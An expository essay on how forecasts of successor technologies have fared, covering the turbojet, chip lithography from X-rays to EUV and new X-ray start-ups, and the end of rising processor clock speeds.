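# The track record of predicted successors to stalled technologies

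## What a successor forecast claims and how to score it

When a technology's improvement slows after years of steady progress, people who know the field often name the method they expect to replace the current one and restore the earlier pace. Such a prediction is a successor forecast, and it concerns a stalled trend, which is a measure of technical performance or cost that has stopped improving at its earlier rate or that people widely expect to stop. The incumbent is the method that has produced the trend so far, and the named successor is the replacement the forecasters predict.

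Chip-making offers an example. Manufacturers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, and the smallest feature they could print kept shrinking through the 1960s and 1970s. In the late 1970s, industry experts calculated that optical printing would soon reach its limit, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it before the end of the 1980s. The trend was the shrinking feature size, the incumbent was optical printing, and the named successor was X-ray or electron-beam printing.

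The experts claimed both that the incumbent would reach a limit by a certain date and that the successor would take over by a certain date. These claims rest on different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because the first seems to supply the reason for the second. A claim about a limit can be based on years of measurements of working machines, while the proposed successor usually works only in a laboratory or does not work yet.

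Either claim can be wrong while the other is right. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators began to compete with them, so the icebox had not reached its limit, but the refrigerator still replaced it. A technology can also reach its limit when predicted without the named successor arriving, which leaves the trend stalled until something else revives it. Both claims failed in the chip example, since optical printing still dominated the industry when Henderson (1994) traced its history in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*.

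A forecast's date matters as much as the technology it names. Nobody can refute a prediction that X-rays will one day replace light, because it sets no deadline. A successor that arrives twenty years late has not fulfilled the forecast, because everyone who was counting on the trend had to manage without it in the meantime.

### The S-curve

Most successor forecasts rely, openly or not, on a pattern called the S-curve. A technology's performance, plotted against time or total engineering effort, often rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Progress is slow at first because nobody knows which design works best. It speeds up once an industry settles on one and engineers can concentrate on improving it. It slows again when the easy gains run out and the same money buys less improvement. The choice of horizontal axis matters, since a curve plotted against time can flatten because the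 engineers have run out of ideas or merely because their employer has cut the budget.

The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve climbs, and m is the midpoint, the date when performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter and the formula reduces to L·e^(−km)·e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product L·e^(−km), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling period leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. A forecaster who has only early figures therefore cannot tell a low ceiling that is near from a high ceiling that is far off.

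One way round this is to take the ceiling from physics, as Richard Foster did in a 1986 book on innovation. As Henderson summarises the argument, the limit on how efficiently sails turn wind into motion caps a sailing ship's speed, however much designers refine the ship. Other writers located the ceiling in the design itself. Devendra Sahal suggested in 1985 that engineers improve a mature design mostly by making it bigger, smaller or more complicated, until these changes make it unworkable.

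Foster also described technologies as following one another in a chain of S-curves. A new method is immature and performs worse than the old one at first, then improves quickly while the old one levels off, and eventually overtakes it. Together, the overlapping curves form one long rise, which is why a trend can outlast every technology that contributed to it. This describes a good deal of industrial history reasonably well. But it is seriously incomplete as a basis for forecasting, because the forecaster still has to work out which technology comes next and how long the gap before it will be.

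Henderson accepts that the S-curve often fits a technology's history in retrospect, but objects to using it to predict a technology's limit. Part of the case against such predictions is that several old technologies passed their supposed limits. Besides the icebox, examples include steam locomotives, which gained major innovations when diesel-electric engines appeared, and gaslight, which improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drives, added that predictions of a limit can be self-fulfilling. A firm that believes its current technology is near its limit moves its money to the alternative, and the neglected technology stops improving. Anyone scoring such a forecast therefore has to ask whether the old technology reached a limit or lost its funding.

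### A correct call: the piston engine and the turbojet

The best argument for taking these forecasts seriously comes from aviation. In his 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet, the historian of technology Edward Constant coined the term "presumptive anomaly". A presumptive anomaly arises before any failure has happened, when science shows that a method that still works well must fail under future conditions, or that a quite different method would do much better under them.

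In the 1920s nearly all aircraft flew on piston engines that turned propellers. The power of these engines rose from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945, according to Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*. A forecaster who had drawn the S-curve for horsepower would have seen no reason to look for a replacement.

Designers knew that aircraft could fly faster at high altitude, where the air is thinner. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) explains that piston engines, however, had trouble drawing enough oxygen there, even with a supercharger (a pump that forces extra air into the cylinders), and propellers had less air to push against. High speed also caused trouble because air flowing over a wing or propeller blade no longer behaves much like an incompressible fluid as it approaches the speed of sound, so drag rises sharply and lift falls. By 1939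 the fastest aircraft were running into these effects, and some went out of control and crashed.

Frank Whittle, a British air force cadet, had started looking for an alternative long before that. *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, a commentary from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), dates the start of his search to 1928 and his provisional patent application to January 1930. In between, according to Arthur, Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a propeller driven by a turbine, and a ducted fan turned by a piston engine. His answer was to replace the piston engine with a turbine. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves the back of the engine and pushes the aircraft forward.

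Hans von Ohain, working separately in Germany, calculated in 1934 that a jet engine could propel an aircraft at 500 miles per hour and weigh about a quarter as much as a piston engine, though it would burn a lot of fuel. A jet aircraft with von Ohain's engine flew on 27 August 1939, and one with Whittle's followed in May 1941. Meher-Homji writes that within a few years the jet had made piston aircraft engines essentially obsolete. Light aircraft continued to use piston engines, which could no longer compete with jets on speed.

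Physics can expose a limit well in advance, and engineers can use that knowledge to name the right successor, but physics does not make the answer obvious. In *Engineer in charge*, a history of the American government's Langley aeronautical laboratory, Hansen (1986) devotes a chapter, *Exploring Unknown Technology*, to people who had access to much the same science and got the answer wrong. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards analysed jet propulsion and found "no prospect whatsoever" that it would ever be of practical value, even to the military. He calculated that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a conventional engine for the same thrust.

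The calculation was sound, but it assumed that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as the industrial turbines of the day and that 250 miles per hour was the highest speed worth considering. Langley's engineers accepted the conclusion and mostly left jets alone for over a decade. In 1928 the head of the laboratory advised against further work, saying that jets offered no theoretical advantage "with the possible exception of" very fast military aircraft, which is where their advantage turned out to lie. In January 1939 Eastman Jacobs, a Langley engineer, finally ordered a fresh analysis at 500 miles per hour, and at that speed the objection no longer held.

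Even then, Langley chose the wrong machine. Jacobs's group built a hybrid in which an ordinary piston engine drove a fan inside a duct, with fuel burning behind it for bursts of extra thrust. Because of secrecy, the group didn't know about the turbojets already running in Britain and Germany, and the project ended in March 1943. The engineers were right that high speed called for something new. Forecasters who argue from physics are more likely to be wrong about the replacement than about the old method's limit, because by then the old method's physics is well known but the engineering of the new one isn't.

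### What delays a successor and what prolongs an incumbent

The principle of the gas turbine was much older than Whittle. John Barber patented the cycle in England in 1791, with a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. There is no record that anyone built the engine, and it probably would not have run, because its piston compressor would have used too much of the power. The parts needed to make the idea work were not available for nearly another century and a half.

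Students of technology strategy call this sort of obstacle an emergence challenge, a bottleneck in the parts, materials or tools that a new technology needs to perform as promised. Whittle faced several at once. The turbojet needed a compressor that raised air pressure fourfold at 80 per cent efficiency, when the existing standard was two and a half times at 65 per cent. It also had to burn fuel ten times as intensely as the best boilers did. In January 1939 alone, Whittle's team tried ten types of vaporiser, the device that turned the fuel to gas before it burned. Combustion problems continued until the autumn of 1940, when Isaac Lubbock of Shell supplied a burner that sprayed the fuel in as a fine mist. These obstacles affected only when the turbojet would succeed, not whether it was the right idea.

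An extension opportunity is an improvement in surrounding parts, or in users' skills, that lets an old technology pass its expected limit. The supercharger did this for the piston engine, which would otherwise have run short of air at much lower altitudes. Henderson explains in detail why forecasters miss such opportunities. People who have spent years refining one design come to treat the quality of its components and the habits of its users as fixed. They put those values into a correct physical formula and get a limit that looks like a law of nature but partly reflects their current equipment. Buckingham made the same mistake about a successor by assuming that turbines would stay heavy.

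An unsolved emergence challenge holds back the successor, and an extension opportunity keeps the incumbent in use for longer. Since both factors can only delay the changeover, a forecaster who compares just the two core technologies, such as light and X-rays or pistons and turbines, will tend to expect it too soon.

### Three questions for every case

The first step in scoring any successor forecast is to check whether the limit bound when predicted, meaning that it held back the measured performance of the incumbent technology. If the incumbent kept improving past the forecast date or the forecast level of performance, the limit did not bind as predicted. If the incumbent stopped improving because its owners cut off funding, the forecast deserves at most partial credit.

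The next question is whether the named successor entered wide use and, if so, how late. Wide use means ordinary production for ordinary customers. Prototypes and subsidised demonstration plants do not count, since a technology can remain at that stage for decades. Lateness is the time between the date the forecasters gave and the start of wide use. If they gave no date, lateness cannot be measured.

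The last question is whether the original measure returned to its earlier rate of improvement, and by what means. The measure has to stay the same throughout, because somebody defending a failed forecast can nearly always find a different one that did well. In aviation in 1935, for example, horsepower and speed gave opposite impressions of the piston engine. The means matter because a trend can recover without the named successor. Engineers may extend the incumbent, or a method that nobody had named may restore the trend.

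The turbojet forecast scores well, with some qualifications. Propeller-driven aircraft did reach their speed limit, roughly a decade after Whittle began to worry about it, although his reasoning did not depend on a particular year. Both sides were producing turbojets before the end of the Second World War. Turbojets continued the rise in aircraft speed, passing the speed of sound in level flight in the 1950s. They were dominant only briefly, however, because the turbofan, a close relative in which the turbine also drives a large fan at the front, superseded the original design in the early 1960s.

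The same three questions apply to a recent forecast about large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In this forecast, ever-larger pretraining is the incumbent and reasoning compute is the named successor. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. Reasoning compute is the computation a model uses during inference to work through a problem. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

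## Chip lithography: X-rays, electron beams and extreme ultraviolet

Manufacturers build a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and each layer begins with lithography, the printing step. A lens focuses the image of the mask onto a light-sensitive coating called the resist. A developer then washes away the exposed parts, and the rest acts as a stencil for the next stage of manufacture. In the early 1990s a chip could go through this cycle twenty times, and each new pattern had to line up with the ones below it.

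Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the industry judges its printing machines mainly by the smallest feature they can print. Diffraction sets that size. Light spreads out as it passes through the fine openings of the mask, and a lens that catches only part of the spreading light forms a blurred image. The Rayleigh criterion expresses this as a formula:

resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

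Resolution here is the width of the narrowest printable feature, so a lower number is better. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k covers everything else, including resist quality and how tightly the factory controls its process.

A manufacturer can therefore print finer lines by shortening the wavelength, building a larger lens or lowering k. The forecasters of the late 1970s thought only a shorter wavelength would help much, and X-rays and electrons have far shorter wavelengths than light.

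### The forecast recalculated

The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). As Henderson reconstructs the calculation, experts took k to be about 1.0 and believed that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. Dividing 436 by 0.167 gives about 2,600 nm, or 2.6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). They also expected wavelengths much shorter than 240 nm to be hard to use, so the predicted limit of optical printing was 1.44 µm, the result for 240 nm.

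The figure for the aperture had a proper argument behind it. A larger lens gives a sharper image, but the image stays sharp over a smaller range of distances above and below the wafer surface. This range is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Around 1980 chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the finest feature. If k is 1.0, combining this requirement with the formulas for resolution and depth of focus cancels out the wavelength and gives a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Under these assumptions, a lens with a larger aperture would have had too little depth of focus at any wavelength.

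But the threefold margin was only what factories were used to. During the 1980s chipmakers put more and more work into controlling focus, and the leading ones came to accept a depth of focus about equal to the feature width. The same algebra then allows an aperture of 0.5. Over the same period better resists and tighter process control brought k down to about 0.8 in production and to 0.5 or less in research. Putting these values through the Rayleigh formula moves the limit a long way:

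| Assumptions | Limit with 436 nm light | Limit with 240 nm light |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1.0, aperture 0.167 (the forecast) | 2.6 µm | 1.44 µm |
| k = 1.0, aperture 0.5 | 0.87 µm | 0.48 µm |
| k = 0.8, aperture 0.5 | 0.70 µm | 0.38 µm |
| k = 0.5, aperture 0.5 | 0.44 µm | 0.24 µm |

The resolution in the bottom row is six times finer than the forecast at the same wavelength. Larger lenses account for a factor of three and the lower k for a factor of two. The experts had expected wavelength to be the deciding factor.

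Henderson collected data on every development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. This evidence shows why the limit of 0.167 looked so solid. From 1974 to 1980 the standard machine focused its image with mirrors, and engineers found it very difficult to push that design past 0.167. The limit of the existing machines happened to match the limit from the focus rule, which must have made the number more convincing. Machines with glass lenses, which could go higher, went on sale in 1978, but no one could be sure until 1980 that customers would accept them. The experts also regarded lens-making as a mature science. Then Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the business and made a series of advances that took years to reach their Western rivals.

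This is the detailed evidence for Henderson's view that experts mistake current performance for a physical limit. Henderson also warns that hindsight can mislead. If X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have explained neatly that optical printing ran out of available wavelengths and was replaced, just as the formula predicted. The forecast would have come true even though its reasoning about lenses was wrong.

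Even Henderson's 1994 paper on the failure of such forecasts includes a new one. By then experts put the limit of optical printing at about 0.2 µm, which implied that another technology would replace it in leading-edge work within three or four years. Four years later, *EUV Lithography*, by the Intel scientist Bjorkholm, reported that factories were printing 0.2 µm features with 248 nm light. Machines using 193 nm light were in advanced development, and the industry believed they could reach 0.1 µm, though with great difficulty.

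### Why X-rays and electron beams lost

The rival methods always had enough resolution. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, recalls that a focused electron beam drew lines narrower than 100 nm in 1960 and made a 10 nm feature three years later. Factories using optical lithography took about half a century to approach that resolution.

Electron beams were too slow for mass production. Light exposes a large part of the pattern at once, while a focused beam has to draw it bit by bit. Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* reports that in 2010 an optical machine could print a layer on 200 wafers an hour, while an electron-beam machine managed a fraction of one wafer. Newer electron-beam designs were expected to reach five to seven wafers an hour. At least one company had used electron beams for limited production by 1977, and the method remained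 in use for research and specialised work such as making masks.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the first working devices with X-ray printing in 1972, and IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in it. The method had a different set of problems. Almost nothing bends or reflects X-rays, so the machines had no lens to shrink the image. The mask had to sit almost against the wafer and carry the pattern at its final size, whereas the pattern on an optical mask could be five times larger. X-rays also pass through ordinary mask materials, so developers had to find new ones, and the masks they made were fragile. Producing bright enough X-rays typically required a particle accelerator.

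These were emergence challenges of the kind that held up the turbojet, and progress in optical printing kept making them worse. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 µm, which would have been enough to replace optical printing if it had stalled at 1.44 µm. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 µm, roughly a tenth of the original target, to be worth buying, and its mask had to be drawn at the same scale.

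IBM's spending is also relevant to Christensen's point about self-fulfilling predictions. The predicted successor in lithography received a great deal of money, and the incumbent still won. The forecast's failure is therefore more informative than it would be if nobody had tried to develop the successor.

Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), an article from Bell Labs, gives a plainer economic reason, which is that it had "always been more economical to push incremental improvements" than to replace the optical method. The economic explanation is more useful to a forecaster because it includes a condition for change. A successor can take over when extending the old method once more costs more than switching, and optical printing had not reached that point in 2001.

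### 157 nm light and a film of water

In the late 1990s the industry again expected to need a successor, this time in about 2005. The candidates were X-rays, ion beams, a faster form of electron-beam printing that projects a whole image, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV), light with a wavelength of roughly 13 nm. Bjorkholm noticed that the date was already slipping. A few years earlier people had assumed that 100 nm chips would require one of these methods. By 1998 they expected 193 nm light to be enough, and some were discussing a move to 157 nm, which would postpone the successor further.

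The move to 157 nm light looked safe because each earlier cut in wavelength had worked. Rothschild, whose colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built experimental 157 nm equipment, writes that it seemed the preferred path from 1997 to 2003. Developers made good progress on lasers and resists, but the lenses needed large amounts of nearly perfect calcium fluoride crystal, which was hard to grow at an acceptable cost. The process also needed special masks and protective covers for them. The industry gave up on 157 nm and turned to filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which most people had considered impractical.

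The method, called immersion, works because the numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever touches the wafer. That index is 1.0 for air and 1.44 for water at 193 nm, and designers built lenses with a numerical aperture of 1.35. Put another way, 193 nm light has a wavelength of 134 nm in water, so immersion gave the industry a shorter effective wavelength than the 157 nm programme had promised in air, and let it keep the 193 nm laser.

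By 2010 k had fallen to 0.27, and the formula then gives 193 × 0.27 / 1.35, or about 39 nm. The industry was now close to a firm limit, because k cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, which with this light and lens means about 36 nm. Engineers got past it by forming each layer in several steps. In double patterning, they print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps. In another version, they print the lines once, coat the sides of each with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. The spacing halves, and the effective k can fall to 0.15, which gives about 21 nm. The extra steps slow production and raise costs, and with two exposures, any misalignment between them makes the line widths uneven.

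Rothschild quotes an expert who wrote in 2002 that EUV or projected electron beams would be necessary from the 45 nm generation onwards, "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". (Rothschild explains that the industry's roadmap labelled each generation by half the spacing between the finest repeating lines.) Chipmakers reached 45 nm with optical lithography by 2010. Immersion was arguably such an invention, so the forecast was not strictly false. But a company deciding where to invest has to act on the expected case, which was a new technology at 45 nm.

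The people who worked on immersion also did not foresee how small the features it printed would become. Flagello noted in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* (2016) that factories were using it to print features one-twentieth as wide as the wavelength of the light, and added, "Nobody predicted this." Flagello worked for Nikon, which sells optical machines and had a reason to praise them, but the failed forecasts support the remark.

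Extensions are hard to predict too. After immersion in water succeeded, a liquid with a higher refractive index seemed the obvious next step, but the clear liquids that chemists tested reached only about 1.65, and by the end of 2008 the gain looked too small to justify the investment. Rothschild cites this and the 157 nm failure as warnings against extrapolating from the latest success. Rothschild suggested printing simple grids with interfering beams of 157 nm light and reaching 11 nm by 2022 with double patterning. Manufacturers of leading-edge chips adopted EUV instead.

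### Two decades of work on extreme ultraviolet

In theory, EUV made small features easier to print again. In 1998 Bjorkholm and colleagues were building a camera with a numerical aperture of only 0.1. With 13.4 nm light and an undemanding k of 0.6, the resolution formula gives a minimum feature size of 80 nm, and the depth of focus stays above half a micrometre. To print features of similar size with 193 nm light, engineers would have to push every part of the process toward its limits.

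Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a near vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even mirrors reflect EUV poorly unless they are coated with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the best coatings of 1998 reflected 68 per cent of the light. If light bounces off a mask and four such mirrors, only about a seventh of it reaches the wafer. An EUV machine therefore needs a very powerful light source to expose wafers at a useful speed, which nobody had at the time.

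Bjorkholm listed the other unsolved problems openly:

- Each mirror had to match its ideal shape to within 0.25 nm. The first one completed was off by 0.44 nm.
- There was no known way to repair a flaw in a mask's reflective coating, so the coating had to be free of defects from the start. A cleaner coating process had cut the number of larger defects by a factor of about 1,000, and that was still not enough.
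- Optical masks have a thin transparent cover, a pellicle, to keep dirt off. A cover of that kind would have absorbed too much EUV light.
- Standard resists absorbed the light within their top 100 nm, so developers had to design new ones.

The engineers thus knew about the main obstacles two decades before EUV entered production. The schedule failed because nobody could predict how long the obstacles would take to solve, and the machine was useless until all of them were solved. The light source was probably the hardest. The design that eventually worked, from the Dutch company ASML, fires a laser at droplets of tin, turning them into a hot plasma that emits EUV. Shortly before the first production use, DV Hardware, citing EE Times, put the output at about 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, well below the 200 an hour that optical machines processed in 2010. Defects in the resist were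 about ten times too common for the next generation, 5 nm.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, started volume production with EUV in the second quarter of 2019, on an improved version of its 7 nm process. (By then, the names of process generations no longer corresponded to any measured feature.) The company cited source power of more than 250 watts in daily operation as a sign that the machines were ready. Intel, which had helped to pioneer EUV more than twenty years earlier, was using the machines for development but would not say whether or how its next products would use them, according to Merritt's *Intel Says EUV Ready, Challenging* (2019). EUV then spread quickly, and AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024) reports that TSMC had ten times as many EUV machines in 2024 as in 2019.

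The sceptics have a mixed record as well. In 2005 Pease called it "irrational" to keep pursuing EUV and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography in mainstream production within ten years. The ten-year forecast was correct, and considerably better than the official expectations of the time. But abandoning EUV would have been a mistake, because the machines of 2019 came out of that work.

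### Ten changes of technology compared

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, two scholars of business strategy, examined ten transitions in lithography between 1972 and 2009. For each one, they compared how serious an emergence challenge the new technology faced and how large an extension opportunity the old one had with how long the new technology took to dominate the market. One new technology became dominant within a year, while others never did.

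Crossing the two factors gives four regimes, each with its own expected pace:

| | Little room to extend the incumbent | Much room to extend the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| **Few obstacles for the successor** | Creative destruction: a fast takeover | Robust coexistence: a gradual takeover, with both in use for a long time |
| **Serious obstacles for the successor** | Illusion of resilience: little change until the obstacles fall, then a fast takeover | Robust resilience: the slowest takeover, if it comes at all |

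Adner and Kapoor found that the pace of substitution broadly followed this pattern.

X-ray printing in the 1980s clearly belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, where the old technology can still be improved and the new one faces large obstacles. EUV started there too but seems to have moved left as optical lithography became harder to extend cheaply, with k near its minimum and each finer generation needing more rounds of patterning. EUV's obstacles shrank a few years later and its use grew fast, which fits the scheme. A transition can evidently change regime while it is under way, so a forecaster has to keep checking which regime applies.

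Ten cases from one industry are a small sample, and it is much easier to judge the size of an obstacle after somebody has overcome it or failed to. A bigger problem is that the scheme needs an estimate of how far the incumbent can still go, and the experts of 1978 got that estimate wrong. To get it right, they would have had to foresee better lenses from Japan, better resists and a change in their own customers' habits. If they had used the scheme, they would probably have put optical printing in the left-hand column and predicted a takeover as soon as X-ray masks and sources were ready, but they would at least have had to ask about those masks and sources.

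### Scoring the two forecasts

The experts who expected X-rays to take over put the limit of optical printing at 1.44 µm, but optical machines were printing 38 nm features by 2010, nearly forty times finer. X-ray lithography was due to enter wide use by the end of the 1980s and still has not, which makes it 37 years late. Features kept shrinking without it because of better lenses, better resists, shorter wavelengths of ordinary ultraviolet light and more skilful users. Electron beams get the same marks as a replacement for optical printing.

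EUV did much better as a predicted successor, though it arrived late. Optical lithography did not reach its predicted limit around 2005 or at the 45 nm generation. It reached a limit on single exposures later, at about 36 nm, and could then advance only by adding steps. EUV entered wide use in 2019, about fourteen years later than the industry had expected in the 1990s.

The trend held up fairly well. The roadmap that Rothschild cites called for a half-spacing of 11 nm in 2022. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* that by 2025 the finest wiring on TSMC's chips repeated every 23 nm, a half-spacing of 11.5 nm. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may not refer to the same kind of chip, but it puts the industry at most about three years behind plan. Immersion and multiple patterning accounted for most of the progress up to 2019, and EUV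 took over the most demanding layers afterwards. Even EUV now needs multiple patterning to print the 23 nm wiring, although engineers developed that technique to prolong the use of EUV's predecessor.

Lithography machines have become much more expensive. One cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s, two to three million in the early 1990s and more than forty million in 2010. An EUV machine costs about 225 million. Much of the increase paid for speed as well as resolution, so it does not show that each transistor became more expensive, but a forecast that machines would become cheap again would have been wrong.

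The X-ray machine forecast in the 1970s, on which IBM spent its billion dollars, prints at full size from a mask held close to the wafer. EUV shrinks its image with mirrors and owes at least as much to the optical machines it partly replaced, so the two methods are scored separately here. The distinction is complicated by the fact that EUV light lies at the border between ultraviolet and X-rays. EUV's developers first called the method soft X-ray projection lithography, then changed the name to avoid confusion with the older technique. Pease still classed it as a form of X-ray lithography in 2005, and under that classification the 1970s forecast could be counted as correct but thirty years late.

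### X-ray printing returns

EUV is now the established technology, and people expect it to stall too. Hutcheson (2026) reported in *Are there no more wavelengths?* that participants at the industry's main lithography conference in early 2026 were asking whether EUV was the last usable wavelength. ASML's newest EUV machines have a larger aperture and cost about $400 million each, and chipmakers can sometimes get the same result more cheaply by using the previous model twice.

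Several start-ups now propose using shorter wavelengths after all. The best known is Substrate, an American company that came out of secrecy in October 2025 with an X-ray machine powered by a particle accelerator. It had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025). The company says it can print each layer of the most advanced chips in a single exposure and halve the cost of a finished wafer.

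Patel and colleagues, who have worked with Substrate since 2022, went through the company's claims, although they say that the staff who wrote the technical analysis had no access to its confidential information. Substrate's sample images show lines 12 nm wide with gaps of 24 nm, so the pattern repeats every 36 nm, while coming generations of chips need it to repeat every 20 to 22 nm or so. Successive layers line up to within 1.6 nm, compared with about 0.9 nm for the latest EUV machines. The images are still impressive for two or three years of work, and the machine might cost around 40 million dollars. On favourable assumptions, Patel and colleagues estimate a saving of about 25 per cent per wafer, which is half of what the company claims but still a large advantage.

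Shorter wavelengths also have limits that the Rayleigh formula leaves out. Each X-ray photon carries more energy than an EUV photon, so the same dose contains fewer of them, and random variation in where they land can leave a feature missing or join two that should be separate. When the resist absorbs a photon, it releases electrons that blur the pattern by travelling a short way before they cause the chemical change. Stray X-rays can damage transistors in the layers underneath. Wavelength alone therefore predicts the finest printable feature less well than it did in 1978.

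Substrate aims to have customers' first designs ready for manufacture as early as 2028. Patel and colleagues regard volume production by the end of the decade as the best case, which would be extraordinarily fast for the industry. EUV took 21 years to get from Bjorkholm's list of problems to TSMC's production line, with support at various times from several governments and most of the large chipmakers. Substrate also plans to run its own factories, so it has to develop a complete manufacturing process as well as a printing machine.

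*Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) reported in August that a second company, Inversion Semiconductor, is also developing accelerator-based X-ray printing. Another start-up, xLight, is using accelerator technology to prolong the use of EUV. According to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026), it was raising 350 million dollars in June for a light source that would plug into ASML's existing machines, with one accelerator serving up to twenty of them. If that works, the established technology will keep improving while the X-ray companies are still building their alternative, which is the same problem that defeated IBM.

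## Processor speed: new materials, then many cores

Chipmakers have kept making transistors smaller, but since about 2004 this has done much less to speed up processors. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a processor operates its switches in time with a clock signal. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) reports that clock rates rose over forty years from 3 megahertz (MHz, millions of ticks a second) to 4 gigahertz (GHz, billions). Clock rates have risen little since.

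The stalled trend here is how fast one processor can run one program. Several groups of forecasters expected a new kind of switch to replace silicon and keep that speed rising. The industry instead kept silicon and put several processors on each chip.

### Why shrinking once made chips faster

The power a transistor uses in switching, which it gives off as heat, follows a short formula:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

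In 1974 Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer, worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and cuts the voltage in proportion. Capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor takes in for each volt, also falls to 0.7. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so its frequency, or how often it switches, can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so the manufacturer can fit twice as many on the chip and run them 40 per cent faster, and each square millimetre gives off no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

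Smaller transistors can run faster without producing more heat per unit of chip area only if their supply voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a threshold. Designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. That ratio depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

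Dennard's 1974 paper had warned that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale. The leak was negligible for much of the industry's history, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*, it has since approached the same order of magnitude as switching power. Current also began to leak through the insulation under the gate. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling* puts the practical limits at a supply of about 1 volt and an insulating layer seven atoms thick.

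With the voltage fixed, a transistor that shrinks to 0.7 times its previous length and width and switches 1.4 times as often uses about as much power as before in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Even if the clock rate stays the same, heat per square millimetre rises by about 40 per cent. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer design, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004.

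### Intel's 10 GHz forecast

In December 2000, Intel said it would build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, 2000). Its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts at the time. *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes* (Shimpi, 2000) reported that the new chips would need less than 1 volt and that Intel expected to print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV did not reach volume production until 2019.

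Two months later, Intel's architecture chief, Patrick Gelsinger, went further. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he predicted that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations a second. By March 2002, the forecast was that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would run at 30 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

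Intel had some reason to forecast 20 to 30 GHz. In 1989 it had extrapolated twenty years of data to predict a clock rate of just over 250 MHz for 2000, and the Pentium 4 was six times faster than that. The new forecast was also an extrapolation, but in his 2001 paper Gelsinger explained why the trend could not continue. He projected that, on the existing path, the power consumption of future chips would be "prohibitively large for any practical application". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that, if designs did not change, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. Gelsinger suggested specialised circuits, larger on-chip memories and several processors on one chip, none of which would raise the clock rate.

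In May 2004 Intel cancelled two advanced designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in favour of chips with two processors. The company acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (The New York Times, 2004). An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had played no part and that the new direction made more business sense. That is hard to believe, especially as Intel soon cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 as well (*Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*).

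Gelsinger's forecast of a billion transistors was accurate, since Intel's newest processor in 2010 had 1.17 billion. Clock rates that year were between 3 and 4 GHz, at most about a fifth of the forecast. The fastest desktop chips of 2026 reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

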